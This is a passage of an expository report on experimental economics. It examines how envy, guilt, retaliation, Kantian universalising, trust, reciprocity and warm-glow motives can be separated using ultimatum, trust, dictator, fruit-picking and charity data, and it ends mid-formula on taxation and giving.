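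Charness and Rabin had participants choose between (200, 800), which gave the chooser 20% of the money, and (0, 0). Nobody chose (0, 0), although many responders in ultimatum games reject the same 20% share when a proposer offers it. When the other player had acted selfishly first, participants became significantly more willing to choose options that harmed that player. They also stopped making sacrifices for people who were unwilling to make sacrifices themselves, which Charness and Rabin call concern withdrawal. Charness and Rabin concede that their preferred account of how people weigh payoffs, in which people want to help everyone and especially the worst off, cannot explain ultimatum rejections unless they add retaliation.

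### Taking the insult out of the offer

Sally Blount tested retaliation in 1995 by changing who made the offer. Responders stated the lowest share of $10 they would accept. The average was about $2.90 when the proposer chose the split and gained from it, just over $2 when a third party with no stake chose it, and about $1.20 when a random device chose it. If we treat these averages as one person's thresholds, her envy parameter would have to fall from about 0.70 with a self-interested proposer to 0.16 with the random device. A fixed dislike of being behind can't explain this change, because a given split leaves both players with the same money whoever chose it.

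Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher kept a human proposer in their 2003 experiment but changed what else he could have offered. In each of four games he could propose 8 for himself and 2 for the responder. The other option varied:

| The proposer's other option | Responders who rejected 8 and 2 |
|---|---|
| 5 for each | 44% |
| 2 for himself, 8 for the responder | 27% |
| none (8 and 2 again) | 18% |
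| 10 for himself, 0 for the responder | 9% |

In all four games, the responder could accept 2 pounds (in our units), leaving 8 for the proposer, or reject the offer and leave both with nothing. If responders cared only about the final payoffs, whether out of envy, spite or both, they would reject equally often in all four games. The fall in the rejection rate from 44% to 9% must therefore come from the options that the proposer passed up.

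This is strong evidence against envy and spite as complete explanations, but they may still explain some rejections. Even when the proposer had no alternative, and so couldn't have been unkind, 18% of responders rejected the offer. If the same people also reject in the first game, that leaves about 26 of the 44 percentage points for retaliation. The design also can't show whether a responder was judging the proposer's intentions or taking the option he passed up as a standard for what she was owed. Blount's random device bears on the second possibility, because responders accepted smaller offers when nobody had chosen them, though they may also feel that a machine owes them less.

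### The dispute over transferred parameters

If a rejection mixes envy with retaliation, an envy parameter estimated from rejections may not apply to a game in which no one is insulted. Economists disagreed about a related problem. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt used evidence from ultimatum games to choose a distribution of parameters for the whole population. They gave 30% of people an envy of 0, 30% an envy of 0.5, 30% an envy of 1 and 10% an envy of 4. For guilt they used 0 for 30%, 0.25 for 30% and 0.6 for 40%. They then argued that these parameters could account for behaviour in other games, including markets and contributions to a public good.

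Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked criticised this procedure in 2010. They argued that the ultimatum data don't determine the numbers, and that Fehr and Schmidt's choice of numbers, and their changes to them in later work on contracts, made the theory look more successful than it was. Fehr and Schmidt rejected this, replying that they had chosen a distribution consistent with the ultimatum evidence and asked whether it could also fit other games. They considered the later version, with 60% selfish people and 40% strongly inequality-averse people, a simplification that kept the important feature. Charness and Rabin had also understood the 1999 argument to require only about 40% of people to be inequality averse.

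Binmore and Shaked have the better case on identification, because proposers with different levels of guilt, $\beta$, can make the same offer. Each further pound a proposer offers, up to half, costs him 1 pound and saves him the equivalent of $2\beta$ pounds in guilt. If $\beta$ is above 1/2, he offers half. If it is below 1/2, he offers more only because he fears rejection, so a proposer who offers 4 pounds could have a $\beta$ of 0 or 0.4, depending on what he thinks responders will accept. Fear of rejection can also lead him to offer half, so an offer of half doesn't show that his $\beta$ is above 1/2.

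When each person plays only one role in the ultimatum game, the data show how envious responders are and something about how guilty proposers are, but not whether the more envious people are also the guiltier ones. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that they are. This assumption matters in any game where cooperation depends on people who both contribute and pay to punish those who don't.

Fehr and Schmidt's reply still has some force, because a conclusion can hold even when more than one distribution fits the data. As with the woman whose altruism weight lay between 1/3 and 1, a forecast is safe if every value that fits the old data leads to it. But to argue this, a researcher has to try all the values that fit, not just one.

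### The same people in several games

In 2011, Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann had the same people play an ultimatum game, a modified dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, and a public-good game. They calculated each person's envy from the lowest ultimatum offer they would accept. They calculated guilt from choices between keeping 20 pounds, with nothing for the other person, and equal splits of various sizes. Someone who is just willing to swap the 20 pounds for 14 each has a guilt parameter of 0.3, because $20 - 0.3 \times 20 = 14$.

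They found no significant correlation between envy and guilt, though Fehr and Schmidt had assumed one. They also found that inequality aversion predicted behaviour reasonably well for the group as a whole but less well for individuals. If a model predicts that 40% of people will cooperate and 40% do, the group forecast is perfect even if the people who cooperated aren't the ones it predicted. One likely reason the individual predictions were worse is that the lowest offer a person will accept measures her taste for retaliation as well as her envy, and a taste for retaliation doesn't show how she behaves toward someone who hasn't yet done anything.

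In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) estimated preferences for a small number of groups, as a compromise between one set of parameters for everyone and a separate set for each person. They gave 174 Swiss students a long series of choices between two allocations, some of them after the other player had been kind or unkind. They then fitted a finite mixture model, which sorts people into groups and estimates each group's preferences at the same time, without the researchers specifying in advance what the groups are like.

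The students sorted most clearly into three groups. About 40% were strong altruists, who would pay 86 cents to raise the other person's payoff by a dollar when they themselves were ahead, and 19 cents when they were behind. About 50% were moderate altruists, who would pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind. The remaining 10% or so would pay 78 cents to take a dollar from someone ahead of them, but showed no significant willingness to help anyone. No purely selfish group appeared, although simulations indicated that the method would have found one if it existed. The preferences of the three groups stayed much the same over time, unlike those of the groups in two- and four-group models.

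These estimates let us predict how many of the students would reject an ultimatum offer if only payoffs mattered. The roughly 10% who are willing to pay 78 cents per dollar have $k = 0.78$ in the spite formula, so they would reject offers below about 4.40 pounds out of 10. The other 90% value the other person's money even when they are behind, so they would accept any offer. The predicted rejection rate for an offer of 2 pounds is therefore about 10%. This is near the 9% and 18% that Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher observed when the proposer had no fairer alternative, and far from the 44% they observed when he could have offered half. The comparison is loose because the experiments differ, but it suggests that most rejections in the latter case need a motive such as retaliation.

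However, Bruhin and colleagues also estimated reciprocity directly and found that it generally mattered less than concern for payoffs in all three groups, which is hard to reconcile with so large a drop in the ultimatum game. People may retaliate more when someone has directly made them a bad offer than when they choose between allocations in a long list. If so, the strength of retaliation doesn't carry over straightforwardly from one game to another either.

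The students also played ten games in which they could repay someone's trust and two in which they could reward or punish another player. The three-group model, with 12 parameters for all 160 people, predicted behaviour in these games almost as well as a model with four parameters for each person, or 640 in total. As the three-group model implies, strong altruists rewarded others more than moderate altruists did, and the envious group punished unfair actions more than either altruist group. But the envious group also repaid trust when this cost them a moderate amount. People who put no value on another's payoff should never do this, so the model misses some reason these students have for repaying trust.

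The way people sort into groups may also depend partly on who takes part. None of the three groups dislikes both being ahead and being behind, but Bruhin and colleagues cite a study by Kerschbamer and Müller of 3,500 people in Germany in which roughly two-thirds disliked both. That sample came from a much broader population, so groups that predict well among students in Zurich may not fit people outside the university.

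### A rule for everyone

None of these estimates includes the possibility that the woman was following a moral rule. van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, tried to measure one such rule together with envy and guilt. A person who follows it asks how much she would earn if the other player did the same as she does. They call this Kantian morality, after Kant's principle of acting only on rules one could will for everybody. In words, their function is

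$$U = (1-\kappa)\,\text{own} - \alpha\,(\text{gap when behind}) - \beta\,(\text{gap when ahead}) + \kappa\,(\text{own if the other did the same})$$

The parameter $\kappa$ is the weight a player puts on universalising. At 0 she ignores the imagined world, and at 1 her actual payoff no longer matters to her. In the experiment each player has an equal chance of moving first or second, so her strategy has to cover both roles, and she can imagine playing against someone who uses the same strategy.

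This rule discourages some rejections but, on its own, gives no one a reason to reject. If she would offer 3 pounds and reject anything below 4, two people like her would always end up with nothing, so a strong universaliser avoids rejecting offers as good as her own. But if she would offer half, two people like her share the full 10 pounds whether or not she would also reject an offer of 2, because no one in the imagined world makes that offer. A universaliser without envy still cares about real money, so she accepts the 2 pounds, though at $\kappa = 1$ she would be indifferent. Other moral rules, such as always refusing an insult, might still explain a rejection.

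Dictator games cannot separate universalising from altruism, as van Leeuwen and Alger's 2021 version of the paper shows. Suppose two people are equally likely to be the giver and the experimenter multiplies every gift by $m$. An altruist with weight $w$ gives if $wm$ is greater than 1. A universaliser loses a pound when she gives it, but in the imagined world she also receives $m$ pounds when she is not the giver. Her net gain is $\kappa m - 1$, so she gives if $\kappa m$ is greater than 1. If $w$ and $\kappa$ are both 0.4, the altruist and the universaliser both keep everything when gifts double and give everything when they triple.

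They can be told apart in a game where one player responds to the other. Suppose a woman can end the game with 30 points each, or let her partner choose between $R$ points each and 90 for himself with 10 for her. She is sure he will take the 90. If she cares only about the payoffs she expects, she makes the same choice whether $R$ is 50 or 70, because she doesn't expect him to choose the equal split.

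Now suppose she has a $\kappa$ of 1/4, no envy, and enough guilt that she would split equally in his place. If she lets him decide, she loses 20 real points, which count as 15 after weighting. In the imagined world she gains $R - 30$ points in each of the two roles, and at a weight of 1/4 these gains total 10 when $R$ is 50 and 20 when $R$ is 70. She therefore ends the game when $R$ is 50 and lets him decide when $R$ is 70. The observer needs to know what she expects him to do, because otherwise someone who lets him decide in the hope of gaining from it would look the same as someone who does so for moral reasons.

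Van Leeuwen and Alger had 136 participants in Tilburg play 18 such games in both roles and state what they expected others to do. In the six ultimatum games, the proposer chose between 50 points each and an uneven split, and a rejection left each player with 10. Participants accepted 40 points out of 100 in 96% of cases and 15 out of 100 in 81%.

They report estimates for the 112 people whose parameters were of moderate size. When they sorted these people into two groups, 62% had an envy of 0.12 and a guilt of 0.35, and 38% had an envy of 0.18 and no guilt. Both groups had a $\kappa$ of 0.10, and including $\kappa$ improved the fit substantially. Individual estimates of envy and guilt were negatively correlated, at −0.24, which is more evidence against the assumption that they rise together.

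The classification of the smaller group depends on an assumption about risk. If each further euro matters less to people the more they have, the group's estimated guilt falls from 0 to −0.29. Its members then dislike being behind and like being ahead, which is spite. The 2021 version allowed for this risk aversion in its main analysis and called the group spiteful. The 2023 version's main analysis assumes that people are neutral toward risk and describes the same group as merely averse to being behind. The estimate changes because a proposer may offer an equal split out of guilt or to avoid the risk of rejection, so attributing more of the offer to risk aversion leaves less to attribute to guilt.

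The version with risk aversion fits considerably better, which gives the spiteful reading some support. But none of the games offered participants a plain choice between having more money and reducing the payoff of someone who already had less. So no one was observed paying to harm someone worse off, and the label "spiteful" depends on how the function accounts for risk aversion.

The experiment is also less informative about retaliation than one would expect from the number of games. Van Leeuwen and Alger added parameters that let envy and guilt change after an unkind or kind move. For one group, the estimates implied less envy toward people who had been unkind, the opposite of retaliation. They counted every uneven offer in the ultimatum games as unkind, so a responder's rejections reveal only the sum of her envy and retaliation. Separating the two relies largely on how first movers respond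 to the risk of ending up behind, which also depends on their expectations and attitude to risk.

The main estimates don't fit the rejections closely. A member of the larger group has an envy of 0.12 and a $\kappa$ of 0.10. If she would herself propose an equal split, accepting 15 points when the proposer gets 85 is worth $0.9 \times 15 - 0.12 \times 70 = 5.1$ to her and rejecting is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so without noise she would reject. The larger group is 62% of the participants, and its members proposed equal splits about two-thirds of the time, yet only 19% of all participants rejected this offer. The group's envy estimate seems to come more from the other games than from rejected ultimatum offers, which envy was introduced to explain.

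### Spite in the October 2025 paper

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, use the same function and most of the same data to study what drives rejections. They prove that someone with a $\kappa$ below 1 rejects some positive offers if and only if her $\alpha$ is above 0, and conclude that rejections have a spiteful nature. By "spite" they mean a dislike of being behind, which this report calls envy. They leave retaliation out of the function because they want to compare ultimatum and dictator behaviour. Universalising can't produce a rejection, so envy is the only motive left that can. The proof is sound, but it can't count as evidence against retaliation because the function excludes that motive from the start.

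They further conclude that morality amplifies envy. If payoffs count in proportion to their size and the responder's own offer is at least as high as her threshold, she rejects anything below

$$s^* = \frac{10\alpha}{1 - \kappa + 2\alpha}$$

With an envy of 0.5, a $\kappa$ of 0.25 raises the threshold from 2.50 to 2.86 pounds, because universalising reduces the weight she puts on her own money and so losing it through a rejection matters less to her. The threshold depends only on the ratio $\alpha/(1-\kappa)$. A woman with an envy of 0.67 and no morality ($\kappa = 0$) has the same threshold, so rejections alone can't show whether morality amplified the effect of envy.

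Other evidence is just as ambiguous. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite a study by Çelen and colleagues in which people were more likely to reject offers lower than those they would have made themselves. Çelen and colleagues attributed this to reciprocity, but a universaliser does the same, because she avoids rejecting offers as good as her own.

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe then sorted 96 of the Tilburg participants into three groups, assuming risk aversion, and calculated how each group would behave in a standard dictator game and a standard ultimatum game:

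| Share of participants | Envy $\alpha$ | Guilt $\beta$ | Universalising $\kappa$ | Predicted dictator gift | Predicted rejection threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 38% | 1.4% |
| 33% | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.22 | 10% | 0% |
| 38% | 0.28 | −0.30 | 0.19 | 0% | 3.1% |

They describe both the 29% group and the 38% group as spiteful, whether behind or ahead. But a positive $\beta$ in their function means a dislike of being ahead, so the 29% group, whose $\beta$ is positive, is inequality averse, and only the 38% group fits the description. Even the envy of the 29% group is uncertain, because the estimate has a standard error of 0.08.

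The two groups matter because an earlier experiment by Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that rejections were most common among people who gave half in the dictator game and people who gave nothing. The estimates roughly reproduce this pattern, predicting that both generous and ungenerous people reject some offers. But the predicted thresholds average only about 3% of the money across individuals, compared with about 33% in the earlier experiment, and Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe stress that the exercise is qualitative. They attribute the gap to the third of participants with negative envy, the uncertainty about roles and the two-option games.

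The assumed logarithmic utility of money probably contributes as well, because it makes the first few cents very valuable and so hard to refuse. With the same weights and linear utility, the thresholds would be 13% for the generous group and 20% for the ungenerous one, although re-estimating the weights under linear utility would change them too.

### When another game helps

Playing the ultimatum game for 20 pounds instead of 10 doubles the threshold under envy, spite and retaliation, at least when the functions are linear. In that case, observing more games that differ only in their stakes doesn't help distinguish the motives. A new game helps identify the motive when the competing motives predict different choices in it and at least some of the parameters stay the same.

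If envy and retaliation add up, for example, Blount's threshold for offers from a self-interested proposer implies a sum of about 0.70. Her threshold for offers from a random device reflects only envy, which is 0.16, so retaliation is 0.54. This subtraction requires envy to be the same whether a person or a machine makes the offer. A researcher who instead allows a separate envy parameter for each situation can fit both thresholds perfectly, with 0.70 for the proposer and 0.16 for the device. But the researcher then learns nothing about retaliation, because the second situation adds an unknown along with the new threshold.

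Two thresholds can't test whether envy stays the same, because two parameters can always fit them. A test needs another situation in which the estimates could turn out wrong. Bruhin and colleagues used their three groups to predict behaviour in games they had left out of the estimation. The predictions mostly held, but they failed for envious students who repaid trust, which showed that the function lacked at least one motive.

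## Trust, repayment and effort at work: concern or expected return

The envious students in Bruhin and colleagues' study repaid trust in a version of the trust game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995. Two strangers each start with $10. The sender can pass any part of her money to the receiver, and the experimenter triples whatever she passes. The receiver then decides how much to return. If the sender passes all $10, the receiver has $40 and can return $20, so that each has $20, or keep it all.

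If both players wanted only money and the sender knew this, the receiver would return nothing, so the sender would send nothing. In the original experiment, senders passed $5.16 on average and got $4.66 back. People could have sent money for reasons other than trust and returned it for reasons other than gratitude.

### The same $10 for different reasons

Suppose the sender expects the receiver to return a share $r$ of whatever reaches him. Each dollar she passes costs her 1 dollar, brings back $3r$ and leaves him $3(1-r)$ better off. If her altruism weight is $w$, her utility changes by

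$$-1 + 3r + 3w(1-r)$$

for every dollar. A selfish sender who expects 40% back gains 0.20 per dollar. An altruist with a weight of 0.4 who expects nothing back also gains 0.20, and so does someone with a weight of 0.25 who expects 20% back. All three pass the full $10. They also value every smaller amount equally, so if their choices are equally noisy, an observer could watch them play this game forever without telling them apart. Changing the multiplier doesn't help if the expected share stays the same, because behaviour depends only on the combination $r + w(1-r)$.

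The economist Charles Manski made the general argument in 2002. According to Castillo, Cross and Freer, he showed that researchers cannot identify people's decision rules separately from their beliefs. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* points out that the usual assumption that participants have accurate beliefs is circular when the aim is to learn what types of people there are, because it assumes that participants already know this. Without that assumption, the data in general only put bounds on how common each type is.

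We can still learn something about a sender's altruism from a bound on what she expected back. If she passed everything and expected at most 20% back, her altruism weight must be at least 1/6. If she might have expected a third or more, it could be zero.

### Cox's three games

Instead of asking senders what they expected, an experimenter can remove any possibility of repayment. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, did this for senders and made a matching change for receivers, using different people in each of three games:

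| Game | Pairs | Average sent | Average returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | 32 | $5.97 | $4.94 |
| Receiver cannot return anything | 30 | $3.63 | – |
| Sender makes no choice | 32 | – | $2.06 |

In the second game the sender has the same options and the experimenter still triples whatever she passes, but she knows she will get none of it back. Anything she passes must therefore come from altruism or some other concern for how the money ends up. Senders passed $3.63 in this game, so Cox attributes the additional $2.34 passed in the trust game to trust.

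The third game skips the sender's move. Cox gave each pair the amounts that a pair in the trust game had after that move, and the receiver could then transfer money to the sender. For example, if a sender in the trust game had passed all $10, a sender in the third game started with nothing and the receiver with $40. Cox didn't tell the new pairs where these amounts came from, so receivers had no kindness to repay. They transferred $2.06 on average, which leaves $2.88 of the $4.94 returned in the trust game to attribute to reciprocity.

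By this accounting, concern for payoffs explains about 61% of what people sent and 42% of what they returned. The evidence for trust is stronger than the evidence for reciprocity. The difference in sending was significant in all three of Cox's tests, with p-values of about 0.01. For returning, the p-value was 0.018 in a comparison of averages, but 0.061 in a rank test and 0.219 in a test of the whole distributions.

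*How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026), a recent replication, had the same weakness. It repeated the three games online with Americans recruited outside universities. Senders again passed less when the receiver could return nothing, but receivers did not return significantly less when the sender had made no choice. The $2.88 estimate for receivers is therefore much less secure than the $2.34 estimate for senders.

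Even the $2.34 isn't a pure measure of trust. Suppose a woman has an altruism weight of 0.2 and expects 20% back. In the trust game she gains 0.08 per dollar passed, so she passes all $10. In the second game she would lose 0.40 per dollar, so she passes nothing, and subtracting one gift from the other counts the whole $10 as trust. But if she were selfish, she would pass nothing in the trust game either. She gives only because she is altruistic and also expects some money back, so subtraction can't show how much of the gift is due to each.

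This combination may be common, because senders usually lose money by trusting. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that senders lost money on average in the original experiment and many later ones. Cox's receivers returned about 28% of the tripled money, but a sender needs a third of it back to break even. A sender who correctly expected 28% would need an altruism weight of only 0.08 to pass everything.

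One of the paper's referees suggested that senders might hold back in the trust game because they would feel betrayed if they got nothing. Cox replies that this would make the test conservative, because senders would need even more trust to overcome the fear of betrayal. Another referee objected that the three games might bring different norms of fairness to mind, so that people's preferences would change from one game to the next. Cox assumes that preferences stay fixed and leaves the question to later work. Detemple (2024), in *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*, later asked participants how they see these games and found that people perceive the same game quite differently and that their perceptions depend on which game they play first. This gives some reason to question the assumption behind Cox's subtraction, though it doesn't show that the subtraction fails.

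### Disappointing the sender or ending up ahead

Cox's third game may also remove a motive for repayment other than returning the sender's kindness. A sender who passes $10 presumably hopes to get something back, and the receiver may return money because he doesn't want to let her down. Economists call this guilt aversion. Unlike the guilt in the Fehr-Schmidt function, which depends only on payoffs, it depends on what the receiver thinks the sender expects, so an observer has to know that belief too.

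In ordinary trust games, guilt aversion and inequality aversion predict similar repayments. Van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019), in *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, used a version in which the sender starts with 10 tokens, the receiver starts with none and the sender believes that the experimenter multiplies her gift by 4. If she sends all 10, the receiver has 40. An inequality-averse receiver returns 20 to make their payoffs equal, and a guilt-averse receiver also returns 20 if he thinks she expects half.

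The predictions differ slightly when she sends less. If she sends 6, half of the multiplied amount is 12, but a return of 10 makes the payoffs equal because she has kept 4 tokens. This difference is informative only if the observer knows what the receiver thinks she expects, because a guilt-averse receiver who thinks she expects 10 would also return 10.

To pull the two motives apart, van Baar and colleagues secretly changed the multiplier. It was 4 in half of the trials, 2 in a quarter and 6 in a quarter. The receiver knew the true number and knew that the sender always believed it was 4. When she sends all 10 tokens, the motives predict these repayments:

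| Receiver | Multiplier 2 | Multiplier 4 | Multiplier 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality-averse | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Guilt-averse | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| "Morally opportunistic" | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An opportunistic receiver follows whichever of the two moral rules costs him less. When the multiplier is 2, he splits the money equally, although the sender expects more. When it is 6, he gives her what she expects and keeps the surplus she doesn't know about.

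Of the 57 Dutch students who played as receivers, 24 were mainly inequality-averse, 21 opportunistic, 7 greedy and only 5 guilt-averse. A second sample of 102 people had a similar mix. *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population* reports about 40% inequality-averse, 40% opportunistic and 10% guilt-averse receivers in the same game. Van Baar and colleagues suggest that some behaviour earlier researchers attributed to guilt aversion may have been inequality aversion.

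Guilt-averse and opportunistic receivers are harder to tell apart than they appear in the table, because people also want money for themselves. In the researchers' utility function, a guilt-averse receiver who puts a weight of 0.2 on his own payoff returns 10, 15 and about 17 tokens at the three multipliers. An opportunist with the same weight returns 7 or 8, then 15 and about 17. Their returns differ only when the multiplier is 2, and then by just two or three tokens. The researchers could recover the parameters well from simulated choices, but they acknowledge that the parameter separating the moral rules barely affects behaviour when a receiver is greedy.

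The hidden multiplier also can't separate guilt aversion from a wish to look fair. A sender who gets 20 tokens back believes the receiver has split the money equally, whatever the true multiplier was. A receiver who wants to look fair therefore returns 20 every time, as a guilt-averse receiver does.

Van Baar and colleagues scanned the receivers' brains as they played, which gave them data other than choices. In the trials with a multiplier of 4, the guilt-averse and inequality-averse groups returned similar amounts but showed different patterns of brain activity. As expected, activity in 19 of the 21 opportunists was closer to the guilt-averse pattern when the multiplier was 6 and closer to the inequality-averse pattern when it was 2. This suggests that opportunists switch between two ways of deciding. But the researchers needed the choices at the other multipliers to form the groups, and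 the guilt-averse pattern comes from five people.

### Asking people what they expect

Van Baar and colleagues assumed that every receiver thought the sender expected half, after checking that this matched the receivers' average answers. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population using Experimental Decisions*, instead used each person's own answers in an ultimatum game, where fairness and fear of rejection can produce the same offer.

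The participants came from a representative panel of the Dutch population. Each of 377 proposers chose one of eight ways to split 10 euros. An equal split was not an option, so they had to offer slightly more or slightly less than half. They then estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each offer. On average, their estimates were quite far from the true acceptance rates.

Bellemare and colleagues fitted one model with these stated beliefs and another that assumed every proposer knew the true rates. They then used both to predict what a separate group would give in a dictator game. The model that assumed accurate beliefs predicted that 67% would give nothing and almost no one would give 4.50 euros, but 4.50 was the most common gift. The model with stated beliefs correctly predicted that 4.50 would be the most common, although it put too few people there and too many at 5.50. Assuming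 accurate beliefs had apparently meant attributing offers to fear of rejection when they came from concern about inequality.

The estimated preferences also depended on whether the model used people's stated beliefs or assumed their beliefs were accurate. With stated beliefs, envy rose less than proportionally as the gap grew, so the first euro of disadvantage bothered people more than the fifth. This curvature was not significant when beliefs were assumed to be accurate. The stated-belief model also implied that young, educated people and older, less educated people mostly made near-equal offers, but for different reasons. The younger group did so largely because they expected fewer rejections, while the older group disliked being ahead, which Fehr and Schmidt's model treats as guilt. People with more envy also tended to have more guilt, as Fehr and Schmidt had assumed but Blanco, Engelmann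 and Normann had not found.

People's preferences may affect the beliefs they report. An envious proposer knows that he would reject a low offer himself and may assume that others would too. A researcher who treats this belief as independent of his envy will attribute some of the envy's effect to the belief. Bellemare and colleagues cite early psychological experiments in which the probabilities people stated were correlated with how much they valued the outcomes.

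They replied by estimating preferences and beliefs together, allowing the two to be correlated, and found that more optimistic proposers had less envy. They also corrected for wording, because people predicted lower acceptance rates when asked how many would accept than when asked how many would reject. They assumed that the two wordings shift answers by the same amount in opposite directions, and that the beliefs people act on lie in between.

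This accounts for people who judge others by themselves, but not for people who justify their choices afterwards. The researchers asked about beliefs after the offers were made so that the questions couldn't influence the offers. To make his own offer look shrewd, a generous proposer might then say that others would reject low offers. The model assumes that such reporting errors are unrelated to his other characteristics, so it would treat his answer as real pessimism and underestimate his generosity.

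Changing people's beliefs from outside would help, because a change the experimenter causes can't come from their preferences. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe did something close to this when they told new players how earlier ones had behaved. The new senders passed $5.36 on average, barely more than the $5.16 before. But without asking senders what they expected after hearing this, we can't tell whether they ignored the information, had already expected something like it, or became more hopeful in some cases and less in others.

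### When beliefs about altruism do the work

When two people choose at the same time, each may also have to guess how altruistic the other is. Hashidate's *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2021, revised September 2026) studies this in the prisoner's dilemma. In one example, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 2 and the defector gains 2.

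A woman who is sure that her partner will defect gets $-2 + 2w$ from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so she needs an altruism weight of at least 1 to cooperate. If she is sure that he will cooperate, she gets $1 + w$ from cooperating and $2 - 2w$ from defecting, so she needs a weight of only 1/3. If she thinks both are equally likely, she needs 0.6. Hashidate then supposes that weights are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 and that everyone knows this. Everyone cooperates if they all expect cooperation, but if they all expect defection, everyone defects except someone with a weight of exactly 1, who is indifferent. An observer who ignores expectations could therefore judge the same people, with the same altruism, to be either very altruistic or selfish.

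Universal defection is unstable in this example. If people expect even 1% of others to cooperate, about 1.5% will want to, and if expectations keep adjusting to behaviour, cooperation climbs to 100%. But a small change makes defection stable. If the weights run from 1/3 to 0.95, rather than from 1/3 to 1, cooperation dies out when people expect fewer than about 16% of others to cooperate and spreads when they expect more.

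This can happen only when people lose more by cooperating with a defector than they gain by defecting on a cooperator. If the gain from defecting is larger, there is only one outcome in which everyone holds the same correct expectation. Hashidate reports no new experiment but suggests looking for the effect by comparing separate groups that play the same game. If some groups settle on high cooperation and others on low, with few in between, shared expectations are a more likely cause than differences in altruism.

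People may also cooperate to influence what others do. In *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta, 2025), players in groups of five chose in turn. Some did not know their place in the order and saw only their immediate predecessors' choices. A selfish player who might be early has a reason to cooperate, because later players may follow her example. She loses that reason if she knows she is last, but someone who likes to match others' cooperation still has a reason to cooperate. Anwar and colleagues classified about 30% of participants as selfish players who cooperate to influence others. Most people simply defected, and smaller groups acted on social preferences or cooperated unconditionally.

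### Fruit pickers who held back

Employers face a version of the trust game when they pay a good wage and hope for good work. Fehr and Charness describe experiments in which an "employer" offers a fixed wage and a "worker" then chooses how much effort to make. Workers make more effort when the wage is higher, even though the least effort would always earn them the most. The two never meet again in these experiments, but in a real job the worker may also make an effort in the hope of another contract.

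In *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (2005), Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul studied fruit pickers on a British farm. At first, managers paid pickers according to how much they picked relative to the average on their field that day, so one picker's extra effort lowered the others' pay. Partway through the season, managers switched to a fixed rate per kilo. The average picker was at least 50% more productive under the fixed rate.

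Altruism could explain why workers pick less when their pay depends on how their output compares with the average than when they earn a fixed rate per unit. Suppose 40 people work on a field and each earns 50 pounds multiplied by her own output and divided by the average output. The farm pays out 2,000 pounds however much they pick, so any extra pound one picker earns comes out of her colleagues' pay. If she puts a weight of $w$ on their pay, an extra pound is worth only $1 - w$ to her. Under the fixed rate, her effort doesn't reduce their pay, so she values the extra pound in full.

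Bandiera and colleagues calculated that the average picker behaved as if she put a weight of about 0.65 on her colleagues' pay, so an extra pound earned at their expense would be worth 35 pence to her. This estimate depends on how tiring it is to pick faster. In a simplified version with the same pay per kilo under both schemes, a 50% difference in output implies a weight of about 1/3 if the effort of picking one more kilo rises in proportion to the amount already picked. If that effort rises with the square of the amount, the weight is about 0.56. Pickers also held back more when they worked alongside friends, which fits altruism, since people probably care more about their friends' pay.

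But a selfish picker might do the same. If she expects colleagues to punish her for working fast, through unpleasantness or lost favours worth 65 pence for each extra pound she earns, she too is left with 35 pence. Friends may also have more favours to withdraw.

The farm's different crops made it possible to separate the two explanations. Pickers of one fruit could easily see how fast their neighbours were working. Another fruit grew on tall, dense bushes that hid them from each other. An altruist would hold back in both places, because her effort lowers her colleagues' pay whether or not they see her. Pickers held back only where they could see one another. The comparison is between the two pay schemes within each crop, so it doesn't matter if one fruit is slower to pick, provided it is equally slow under both schemes.

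Bandiera and colleagues conclude that pure altruism was not the motive. The 0.65 describes how pickers behaved when colleagues were watching, so it should not be used to predict what a picker would give a colleague in secret. But a picker behind the tall bushes not only had no reason to fear reprisals, she also couldn't check whether her colleagues were holding back. Someone willing to work slowly as long as others did might have sped up just because she couldn't see them. Telling these motives apart would require pickers who can see their colleagues without being seen by them. Those who fear reprisals would then speed up, while those who hold back because others do would keep working slowly.

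## Giving to charity: concern, satisfaction or social pressure

The fruit pickers behaved differently when nobody could see them, and donors to charity may do the same. Someone who gives $20 to a children's hospital may care about the children, enjoy the act of giving or find it unpleasant to refuse. The hospital gets $20 in each case, but donors with different motives would react differently if somebody else paid for the hospital's work, or if they could avoid the person collecting.

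### The charity's total and one's own gift

In 1989 James Andreoni wrote a donor's utility as a function of what she has left to spend, the charity's total funds and her own gift. A pure altruist cares about the total but not about who paid for it. A pure warm-glow giver enjoys her own gift and doesn't care how much the charity has. Andreoni called people with both motives impure altruists. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, use a version with logarithms:

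$$U = (1-A-B)\ln(\text{own spending}) + A\ln(\text{charity's total}) + B\ln(\text{own gift})$$

Here $A$ is the weight on altruism and $B$ the weight on warm glow.

Suppose a woman has $40, others have already given the charity $10, and she gives $20. She could be a pure altruist with $A = 0.6$, a pure warm-glow giver with $B = 0.5$, or an impure altruist with $A = 0.3$ and $B = 0.25$. Every pair of weights satisfying $\tfrac{5}{3}A + 2B = 1$ leads to the same gift, so we can't tell her motive from one donation.

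Now suppose the government taxes her $6 and passes it to the charity. If she has income $M$ and others give $F$, a pure altruist gives

$$g = A(M + F) - F$$

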